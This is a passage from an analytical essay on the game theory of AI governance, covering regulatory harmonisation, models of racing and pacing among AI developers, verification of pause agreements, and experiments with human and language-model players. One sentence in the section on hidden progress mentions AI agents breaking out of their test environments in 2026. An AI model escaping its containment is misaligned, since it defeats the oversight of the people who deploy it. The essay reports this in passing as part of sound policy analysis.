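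Digital products make regulatory arbitrage easy. A government that keeps its rules light can also share in companies' profits through jobs and exports. Lancieri and colleagues give Ireland as an example of a country that attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, somewhat to the detriment of its European partners. They think the AI Act may leave a similar opening. It requires developers to have a policy for complying with European copyright law, but that law may not cover training outside the Union, so developers have some incentive to train models there.

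The game can end in four ways. Governments may keep different rules that companies can adapt to cheaply, as they do for consumer protection. They may harmonise their rules. A Brussels effect may occur, as when Apple put the USB-C socket required by the European Union on iPhones worldwide. Or governments may insist on incompatible rules whatever the cost. The result depends on how far governments' preferences differ and how much companies lose by making separate versions. These two factors correspond roughly to the home gain and the gain per partner in the example.

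Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmentation on AI, with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments regard AI as a matter of national security. The prediction is plausible but hard to refute, since almost any record contains some fragmentation and some cooperation. They do not quantify the payoffs. They also suggest that the United States and Europe might partly harmonise their rules, leaving China more isolated, but this looks less likely now that Washington has moved away from European regulation.

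Drezner's cases suggest that arbitrage does not inevitably make governments converge by cutting their rules to keep companies. Rules on privacy and genetically modified food stayed different for years under the same pressure. Arbitrage does, however, give a government a reason to fear being the only strict one, which discourages it from moving first.

### Which case fits which rule

*Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017), a study of competing standards, does not treat separate standards as harmful in themselves. They are likely to be wasteful when users gain a lot from being on the same system and want similar things, and when sunk costs make it hard to restore compatibility later. No one has measured these quantities for AI regulation, so any claim about which separate rules are wasteful is a judgement.

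Test methods come closest to the case with a home gain of 4. All three powers have reason to want to know whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and few companies or officials have built a business or career on one way of testing for this. A common method also leaves each government free to set its own pass mark. Some conflict remains because a country whose models do badly on one test will prefer another. A common method could also cover only part of China's security assessment, which considers political content as well.

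Governments should care even less whose format they use for incident reports, but a common format may also bring them little benefit. If each partner is worth 1 instead of 3, a power that joins the other two gains 2 and loses 1, so it will join only if its home gain is below 1. A common format becomes valuable when governments exchange the reports. But each would like to read about its rival's accidents without disclosing its own, which is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

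Control of content is the clearest conflict of interest. Drezner found no deal on online speech that both the United States and the European Union would prefer to their own rules, and China is further from both. The American constitution protects much speech that other countries regulate, while China forbids "smearing national heroes and martyrs". Drezner was writing about online platforms, but the same objections apply to what a chatbot may say. Beijing may also value its content rules because they shelter Chinese companies from foreign competition. The home gain here is probably above 8. The exceptions are labels on AI-generated material and bans on sexual deepfakes, where the three powers' laws already overlap.

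Duties to protect people's rights, such as rules against discriminatory hiring software, are harder to classify. Drezner's theory predicts little coordination on them because they affect employers and workers, who cannot easily leave the labour market. Yet Europe delayed its own duties to save costs, and Illinois has discrimination rules that resemble Europe's. This suggests a home gain between 5 and 8, a range in which a trade concession might secure agreement. Lancieri and colleagues note that the European Union already uses trade agreements to spread its regulations. But a government that regards a right as fundamental may still refuse to bargain over it.

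### Mutual recognition and partial standards

Governments can get some of the benefits of a common rule without choosing one. Under mutual recognition, each accepts the other's assessment as good enough for its own market. This works like what Farrell and Simcoe call a converter, such as software that reads a rival's file format. Each side keeps its own system, so no one bears the full cost of switching and they have less to deadlock over.

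Converters need the consent of both sides, and one side may not want to give it. Nintendo used an intellectual property claim to block a converter Atari had built to let its customers play Nintendo's games. A government could likewise accept foreign recognition of its own assessments but refuse to recognise foreign ones. Mutual recognition also lets developers choose the most lenient of the three assessors. Farrell and Simcoe describe a model by Lerner and Tirole in which companies choose the friendliest certifier that customers will still believe. Recognition is therefore safest between governments that trust each other's inspectors, which makes it least available to Washington and Beijing. Without it, developers can still comply with each rulebook separately, much as shops accept several kinds of payment card, but this costs more as the rules become more demanding.

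A partial standard covers only the points on which the parties can agree. Standards bodies often break deadlocks with partial standards that set a common framework and leave room for each company's own options. For AI, the three powers could agree on how to measure a dangerous capability and let each government decide whether a model may be released.

Suppose a partial standard gives each power 1 per partner, instead of 3, and requires no one to switch. With a home gain of 7, each power gets 9, for a total of 27, which is more than under separate rules or a single common one. A partial standard can therefore be the best available outcome where interests conflict. Where they do not, it can prevent a better one. With a home gain of 4, for example, each power gets 6, which is more than the 4 from separate rules, but the total of 18 is less than the 20 from a common rule. The two powers that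 would get 5 under the common rule now have a reason to oppose it.

The parties may also agree only where they have to give up nothing. Drezner expects this for online content, with a few token global agreements that have no means of enforcement and national governments still making the real decisions.

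## Theory of races: when rivals restrain themselves

A country that abandons a common technical standard loses the benefit of sharing it, but a developer that abandons a limit on development may gain a lead. Researchers model AI races to study when rivals would keep such a limit anyway, with no court or world government to enforce it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model that later work still builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution, and the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The winner's precaution is the probability that its AI works. If it fails, the result is a disaster equally bad for every team. Teams may dislike losing to one another, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. In the model, if two teams have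 maximum enmity and skill varies over the same range as precaution, the risk of disaster is 50% when nobody knows how skilled any team is, even their own. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams know each other's skill, the risk is 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

Each team in this model chooses only once, so it cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down. Later models allow this.

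### Racing and pacing

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier". That month, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when firms that care only about profit would do so. In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and each sees what the other has built. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutional readiness, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

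There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both firms face a hazard, a yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Pausing does not remove the hazard at once, because a system that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a smaller rate β. If the two advance together, each firm's profit grows at α − β. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level advance along the threshold at speed *g*. If one falls behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides when to stop and wait.

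The simplest case has the same hazard λ everywhere above the threshold. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and suppose both start exactly on the threshold. Pacing is then worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times a year's current profit, and racing is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ). Pacing pays both firms at least as much when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by going at the speed of safety. If *g* is 0.5, α − β is 0.04 and *r* is 0.06, the cutoff is a hazard of 2% a year. Pacing is worth 25 years of current profit, while racing is worth 33 at a hazard of 1%, 25 at 2% and 20 at 3%.

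This cutoff describes what the firms would choose together. Whether each will hold back by its own choice depends on two cutoffs. The lower one is the same 2%, because a firm that races forever gets at least the racing value whatever its rival does, so pacing cannot last if racing is worth more. The upper one is (1 − *g*)α, above which racing is no longer an equilibrium. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, it is 5%.

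| Hazard per year | Which patterns are equilibria | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 2%** | Racing | Both firms do better by racing |
| **2% to 5%** | Racing and pacing | Both prefer pacing, but neither gains by slowing down alone |
| **Above 5%** | Pacing | A leader on the threshold would slow down even if its rival never did |

The middle range is a stag hunt, and racing there is a coordination failure. This range exists because each firm's progress hurts the other. A firm gives up growth at rate α if it slows down alone, but only α − β if its rival slows down too. If β were zero, the two cutoffs would coincide, and firms would race only when racing was better for both.

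Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.8% and 2%, so a hazard of 3% would now rule out perpetual racing. Fudenberg and Koh find the same effect when the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, and in that case patience also favours pacing.

However, the pacing pattern protects firms only if they adopt it early enough. Suppose the hazard is 3% and the firms are level but already above the threshold. They would have to pause and bear the danger while safety caught up. The model's formulas imply that if the pause had to last more than about five years, both firms would do better to keep racing.

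These numbers are all invented, and nobody has measured α, β, *g* or λ for the AI industry. The model probably understates restraint in one respect, because firms that also cared about harm to everyone else would pace at lower hazards.

### Hidden progress and the effects of transparency

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A developer that cheats can race at full speed for the whole lag, and it keeps the lead it has built when the rival finds out and starts racing too.

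In the example above, pacing holds up with a lag of up to nine years if the hazard is 3%, four years if it is 2.5% and ten months if it is 2.1%. If growth, discounting and danger all ran ten times as fast, the limits would be eleven months, five months and one month. Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Firms could gain by letting outsiders report on their internal progress, since a rival would then respond sooner. But this version of the model assumes that a system creates danger only once a firm deploys it, which fits badly with the agents that broke out of their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

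Faster detection is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied firms that cannot restart once they stop. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, each may race forever, because stopping would not make its rival stop in time. If they learn quickly, they eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second.

In the next version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster. Faster detection can do harm in this middle range because a firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so firms that would have stopped at once now wait. Stopping at once becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

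Armstrong and colleagues found that information raised the risk, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly found that it helps. The results are compatible because they concern different information. Learning that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to hurry, but a firm has a reason to slow down if it learns that its rival has done so. Ideally, an inspection regime would reveal whether each side was keeping the agreement and as little as possible about how capable its systems were. In practice the two are hard to separate, because checking a limit on capability requires someone to measure capability.

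### Four worlds for two states

Rival states may differ in capability from the start. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant thinking) and pausing to make it safe. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

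Four quantities determine the outcome. The capability gap is how far the front-runner leads. The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the winner takes all. The harm from lost control *C* is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, relative to the benefit of a safe win. Uncertainty σ is how poorly a lead in capability predicts who will win. A state that races gains speed but, if it wins, has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both states.

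If both states start level, each will pause when it expects the other to pause, provided that

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × ½ − 1.

When one state is ahead, the ½ in each state's formula becomes its rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A second formula gives the higher cost at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. Together the two formulas produce four "worlds". The table shows the values of *C* for each world when the winner takes all and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). In the last column, the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

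| World | Stable outcome | Level rivals | Clear front-runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| **Trust** | Both pause or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| **Subversion** | Front-runner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Safe harmony** | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

A capability gap makes it easier for the front-runner to pause, because it gives up less control by pausing, but it also makes the laggard harder to persuade, since skipping precautions is its best chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern in the laboratory, where players who fell behind chose the unsafe option more often.

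Reducing the winner's advantage makes a pause easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, evenly matched rivals leave the Preemption world at a cost of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Greater uncertainty also makes a pause easier, because extra speed then adds less to a rival's chance of winning. When σ is 0.2, evenly matched rivals leave Preemption at a cost of 0.8 and reach Safe harmony at 2.2.

The assumed 15% risk is the weakest part of the model. Roussel and colleagues support it with surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes at 10% or more. The 38% to 51% range is a share of researchers, not a probability of catastrophe. The surveys also covered AI in general, while the model's figure should be the extra risk from racing instead of pausing.

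The model also uses the 15% risk to set how much speed a state gains by racing. If the risk were 5%, that gain would shrink too, and the harm from losing control would have to reach 2.9 before a pause between evenly matched rivals could hold. But racing might be just as fast as Roussel and colleagues suppose and less dangerous. With a 5% risk and the original gain in speed, the harm would have to reach 6.8.

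The payoff from pausing is also generous in this model. When both states pause, one of them still ends up with superintelligence that is certain to be safe. The pause is therefore a delay that solves the safety problem, not a permanent ban. A government that expected to wait for decades, or doubted that waiting would make superintelligence safe, would find a pause much less attractive.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe that losing control of AI would be very harmful, which would move them away from Preemption. They cite President Biden's order on AI safety as one example, but its later revocation shows that official concern can also fall.

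### How slow detection breaks a deal

Once two states have agreed to hold back, each must decide whether to keep the agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) gives a simple condition for keeping it. The report is about AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to a rival what the chip had been used for, or block forbidden uses, but the condition applies to any method of verification.

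Let cooperation be worth 1 and a safe victory in the race be worth U(W). P(doom) is the probability that an open race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the probability that the first side to defect goes on to win. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) and 0.1 for P(doom). The deal then holds as long as the cheat's chance of winning is below 74%. If the rivals were evenly matched and cheating was detected immediately, that chance would be about 50%. The longer detection takes, the larger the lead a cheat can build. Suppose, for illustration, that each month of delay adds four percentage points to the cheat's chance of winning.

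| Months before detection | Cheat's chance of winning | Value of cheating (keeping the deal = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 58% | 0.78 |
| **5** | 70% | 0.95 |
| **8** | 82% | 1.11 |
| **11** | 94% | 1.27 |

On these assumptions, the deal fails if cheating takes more than about six months to detect. This limit is very sensitive to the value of winning. If victory is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the cheat's chance of winning must stay below 56%, so cheating must be detected within about six weeks. Raising P(doom) to one third brings the limit back to about six months.

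If racing is dangerous enough, the condition holds even for a cheat that is certain to beat its rival. Aarne and Petrie's formula implies that this happens when P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), which is one third in the main example. They give the threshold as 1/U(W), or two thirds, but this does not follow from the formula.

They acknowledge that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe makes cheating look too risky. If losing to a rival were worth 0.5, the cheat's chance of winning would have to stay below 61%, instead of 74%, to deter cheating. By the same reasoning, a leader with an 80% chance of winning an open race expects 1.08 from racing, so it would stay out of an agreement unless the laggard made concessions.

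Chips that block forbidden work, instead of just reporting it, would not necessarily make an agreement more stable. Breaches might become rarer but more decisive, because a state that found a way around the block could gain a large lead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

The time available to respond may also change during an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, so it would slow down as it ran out of things to copy and need 12 months to catch up. The leader must detect a secret advance by the follower and restart its own programme within that time.

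But both sides' compute keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in Gan's example. After a year of pausing, a follower that cheated would catch up in 8.6 months; after two years, it would take 5.7 months. A system that took ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Faster detection costs money, and a government will not pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With Gan's figures, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months, when the time the follower needs to catch up falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

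No evidence supports the values that Gan assigns to survival and control, so the dates are only illustrative. The example also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still lose the race to the most advanced systems, because the leader would restart on schedule and pull ahead again. The conclusion that the window shrinks is more robust than the dates, since it depends only on compute growing while capability stands still. Negotiators could respond by tightening the monitoring each year or limiting compute as well.

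### Punishment and the threat of sabotage

Detection deters cheating only if punishment follows. The simplest punishment is to start racing. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever after any departure from it. This threat is credible in the middle range of hazards, because once one firm races, the other's best reply is to race too. Carrying out the threat also hurts the firm that punishes, whose business falls in value from 25 to 20 at a hazard of 3% in the earlier example.

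A government cannot credibly threaten to resume racing if its rivals know that it considers a race too dangerous. In Gan's example, a government that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting its programme and 0.6 by waiting, so it restarts. Those figures assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both sides race. If the chance were 60%, restarting would be worth only 0.4, and a potential cheat would know that its rival would rather wait.

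Punishment might come from customers instead. In the model used by *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), the public may find out that a team has ignored safety, and the team then earns nothing because nobody adopts its product. This could restrain a company that sells to the public, but it would do little to restrain a secret military programme.

A state could also threaten to attack its rival's AI programme directly. Fudenberg and Koh cite two outlines of how threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres might sustain cooperation between the United States and China, one of them a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Unlike racing, sabotage sets back a state that cheats without requiring the other side to build dangerous systems.

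Its effect shows in Aarne and Petrie's condition. Suppose detection takes eight months, which gives the cheat an 82% chance of winning and makes cheating worthwhile. If the victim then has an even chance of sabotaging the cheat's programme badly enough to restore equal odds, the cheat's overall chance of winning falls to 66%. Cheating is now worth 0.89, and the deal holds.

That calculation leaves out the cheat's response. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war, so the threat is believable only if the attacker would rather run that risk than fall behind. The attacker must also be able to find and reach the data centres, which may become harder as the rival disperses or protects them. A state with that ability could also attack a rival that has kept its word, so sabotage may discourage cheating while making each side more afraid of a surprise attack.

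### When cooperation speeds up development

Some forms of cooperation could make a race more dangerous. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, considers laboratories that share compute, data and designs. Sharing makes each laboratory's project more valuable, so the laboratory deploys sooner and has less time for safety research. On Kapelko's formula, if five years of this research would give a 63% chance of safe deployment, four years would give 55%.

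The argument builds on a model by Tan (2025), in which firms race to deploy even when they expect to lose money. Suppose deployment costs 1, a catastrophe costs 10, deployment is 90% safe and the follower gets 20% of the market. A firm will rush to deploy first once the market is worth about 1.9, although deploying loses money on average until the market is worth 2.8. Tan calls the range in between the "Suicide Region". A costlier catastrophe would raise the 2.8 threshold but not the 1.9 threshold, because a firm suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival deploys.

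Roussel and colleagues conclude the opposite, that states will hold back if they fear catastrophe enough. The conclusions differ because only in their model can one side reduce the overall danger by pausing alone. A state that pauses may still win, and would then win safely. In Tan's model, the danger is the same whichever firm deploys first. Fear therefore restrains a competitor only if that competitor believes its own restraint would reduce the danger, which is more plausible for a leader than for one of many firms close behind.

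Kapelko proposes that a neutral matchmaker arrange the sharing and charge a fee equal to the extra expected damage. The fees would pay for safety research. The scheme fails if that research also makes AI more capable, as safety research sometimes does.

This objection applies more to shared resources and joint research than to a mutual pause. But Aarne and Petrie warn that if an agreement to pause relies on verification alone, both sides keep large amounts of unrestricted compute. If the agreement collapsed, they could immediately turn all of it to the forbidden work, and the resulting race might be faster than the one they had prevented.

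### Two players who agree about the danger

Most of these models have two players, and adding more usually makes restraint harder. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams increased the danger in most cases. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that a more fragmented industry puts more of its resources into speed. A model of two racing powers also leaves out the European Union, which could still affect a race by changing the rewards, for example by closing its market to AI models built in breach of an agreement.

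The theory also treats each player as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer long-term policy. Washington and American companies may also disagree about restraint. A government might sign a pause that its developers try to evade, or refuse to support one that they want.

The models generally assume that the players know the payoffs, including how much the other side values winning. Governments have reason to hide this. A government that wants concessions may exaggerate its willingness to race, and one that plans to cheat will exaggerate its fear of catastrophe.

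*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide for everyone. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas show how this can happen if one firm in the earlier example puts the hazard at 1% a year and the other at 5%. Both firms value pacing at 25, but the first values racing at 33 and the second at only 14. The first therefore races, and the second cannot bring about pacing alone.

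The cautious firm could pay the sceptical one to slow down. The cautious firm estimates that it would gain about 11 from pacing, and the sceptic needs only a little over 8 to offset the loss it expects. The payments would have to come in instalments, because a sceptic paid in full upfront would still rather race.

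## Laboratory experiments on racing and restraint

Experimenters can test the theory of races by paying people to play a game like the one the theory describes. They set the payoffs, so they know what each player stands to gain, whereas nobody knows this about the American or Chinese government.

### A race between pairs of strangers

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100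 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

The players also earned a few points per round. If both chose Safe, each got 1, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Unsafe development was faster and earned more points in every round, but at the end a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. Losers got no prize but faced no risk of a setback.

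In the simplest benchmark, two players each pick one option and never change it. If both choose Safe, they tie, and each can expect 50 points from the prize and 9 from the rounds, or 59 in total. If one of them always chose Unsafe instead, that player would win the 100-point prize and earn 21.6 points from the rounds, but would keep the 121.6 points only with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the maximum risk. Switching to Unsafe does not raise the player's expected score if 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is at least about 0.515.

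Two Unsafe players also tie, and each has an expected payoff of 68(1 − *p*) points. A player who switched to Safe would lose the race and keep 5.4 points. Mutual Unsafe is therefore stable if 68(1 − *p*) ≥ 5.4, which holds when *p* is at most about 0.921. Mutual Unsafe is the only equilibrium when *p* is below 0.515, and mutual Safe is the only one when *p* is above 0.921. Between these values, both are equilibria.

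| Expected points for a player who is | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe against Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Unsafe against Safe** | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| **Unsafe against Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **Safe against Unsafe** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 10% there is hardly a dilemma, since two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. The other two columns are stag hunts. At 60%, a player should choose Safe only if the other is at least 68% likely to do the same. At 90%, that threshold falls to 3%, so on this benchmark Safe play should be much more common than at 60%.

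Real players can change course, which makes unconditional restraint harder to sustain. Suppose one player always chooses Safe, and the other starts with Unsafe and then copies the first player's previous move. The second player gains a half-step lead in the first round and keeps it to the end. In a nine-round race, this player wins the prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Domingos and Han show that always choosing Safe is therefore not an equilibrium at any of their three risk levels. At 90%, the stable strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the other player. This is partly due to a rule peculiar to this game, that a player who finishes half a step behind escapes the setback altogether. The loser of a real AI race would not escape a catastrophe that harmed everyone.

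### What the players did

Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. In the main analysis sample, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels.

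In the 10% group, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This is significantly higher than in the other two groups in a simple comparison of averages, but not in regressions that allow for the influence of paired players on each other. The 10% group was also added months later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that even a large change in risk affected behaviour.

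The results also give little support to the evolutionary model that Domingos and Han built to explain them. In that model, strategies that earn more points spread through a population. At the reference settings, Unsafe play falls from nearly universal to almost nothing once the maximum risk passes about 60%. The model comes close to the data only when payoffs have a much weaker influence on which strategies spread and players behave more randomly.

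After the registered predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the regressions without interaction terms, their odds of choosing it were about 2.3 times as high, equivalent to a 50% chance becoming about 70%. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other side's last move, which people often use in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

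The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the regressions without interaction terms, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Leaders chose Unsafe less often, as expected, only when the regression let the effect of race position vary with both players' previous choices. If both had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out each player's first choice. If only the rival had chosen Unsafe, position made almost no difference. If the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates associate a lead with more Unsafe play.

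In the registered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more inclined to Unsafe play throughout, neither race position (p = 0.064) nor the rival's last move (p = 0.057) was significant. Part of the apparent effect of the rival's move may therefore come from differences between pairs.

The word "drives" is also too strong. Players fell behind by choosing Safe more often than their rivals, not by random assignment, so their position partly reflects what kind of player they were. Domingos and Han acknowledge that their regressions show associations, not causes. They also did not vary the competition itself, for example by having some people play without a rival, so the experiment cannot show that competition made people less safe. It gives only slight support to Roussel and colleagues' prediction that a state that has fallen behind will be hard to persuade to pause. The older tournament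 experiments that Domingos and Han review support the prediction better, because people in them often took more risks when they were unlikely to win.

### Language models in the players' seats

If AI models played such games as people do, researchers could run thousands of races cheaply. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, tested this with the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). They used seven endpoints (specific model versions reached through a company's interface), two from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human players.

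A model can return a valid move without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues first tested comprehension. They collected 685 answers to questions about the rules and the state of play from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always gave the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time, updated the state correctly after a move 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. A model can therefore recall the rules and still lose track of the game, but the test doesn't show whether the seven did so.

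The seven models differed widely in how often they chose Unsafe over the first five rounds. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. Human players chose Unsafe 56% of the time, so by this measure alone GPT-5.4-nano seems to be a good substitute for people.

GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average almost perfectly but played differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model on each population to predict the next move from five facts, including the risk level, the gap between the players and the rival's last move. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight in the predictions for humans, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. If one player switched to Safe, a human rival would probably respond, but GPT-5.4-nano would be much less likely to. An experimenter who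 used it to test whether restraint spreads from one side to the other could therefore get the wrong answer.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall, but almost every time at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven common patterns. The human players produced all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

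Instructions also affected the models' play far more than willingness to gamble had affected the human players'. Among the models that Pham and colleagues tested with different personas, describing the company's executive as highly risk-tolerant rather than highly risk-averse raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results of a simulated contest between "Chinese" and "American" agents might therefore reflect the wording of the instructions more than how either government would act.

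Two of the models also played races with three, four and five competitors. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of competitors, but the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with that number, so we cannot tell from these results whether additional rivals make restraint harder, as most theory predicts.

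### A shared catastrophe

In these races, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Experiments on climate change come closer to the danger that many people fear from AI, because every player loses if the group fails. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes an early version designed by Milinski and colleagues. Six players started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If the fund fell short, they lost everything they had left with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

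If every player paid an equal share of the target, €20, each would keep €20 for certain. A player in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36 at the 10% risk, €20 at 50% and only €4 at 90%. Paying was therefore clearly worthwhile only at the 90% risk, but even then only about half the groups reached the target. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that contributions rose when the risk was high, but most groups narrowly missed the target, so their players had paid most of the money needed and still risked losing what they had left.

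The players in that game knew exactly how much they had to raise. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied what happens when players don't know the amount. They put 400 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid each member of the group 5 cents. Unless the group bought enough chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

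When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, every group failed, whether or not it knew the size of the loss.

Cooperation was still well worth it when the threshold was unknown. Each member of a group that bought all 200 chips would have ended up €14 better off than if the group had bought none, compared with €16.50 for a group that bought exactly 150 when the threshold was known. The joint gain was only slightly smaller, but individuals no longer had a reason to contribute. If the threshold is known and the group is on course to reach it exactly, anyone who holds back a chip causes the catastrophe. If the threshold could be anywhere within a range of 100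 chips, holding back one chip saves the player €1 and raises the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That added risk costs the player 15 cents on average, and the player also loses the 5 cents the chip would have paid.

By the same reasoning, with a range of *R* chips, one more chip at €1 is worth buying if 15/*R* + 0.05 ≥ 1, so *R* can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by varying the range around 150.

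| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| **150** | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results fit the prediction well. With a range of 10 chips, the six groups that did not secure complete safety still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. With a range of 20, no group escaped. The two papers are not fully independent evidence, because the first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they appear to come from the same groups.

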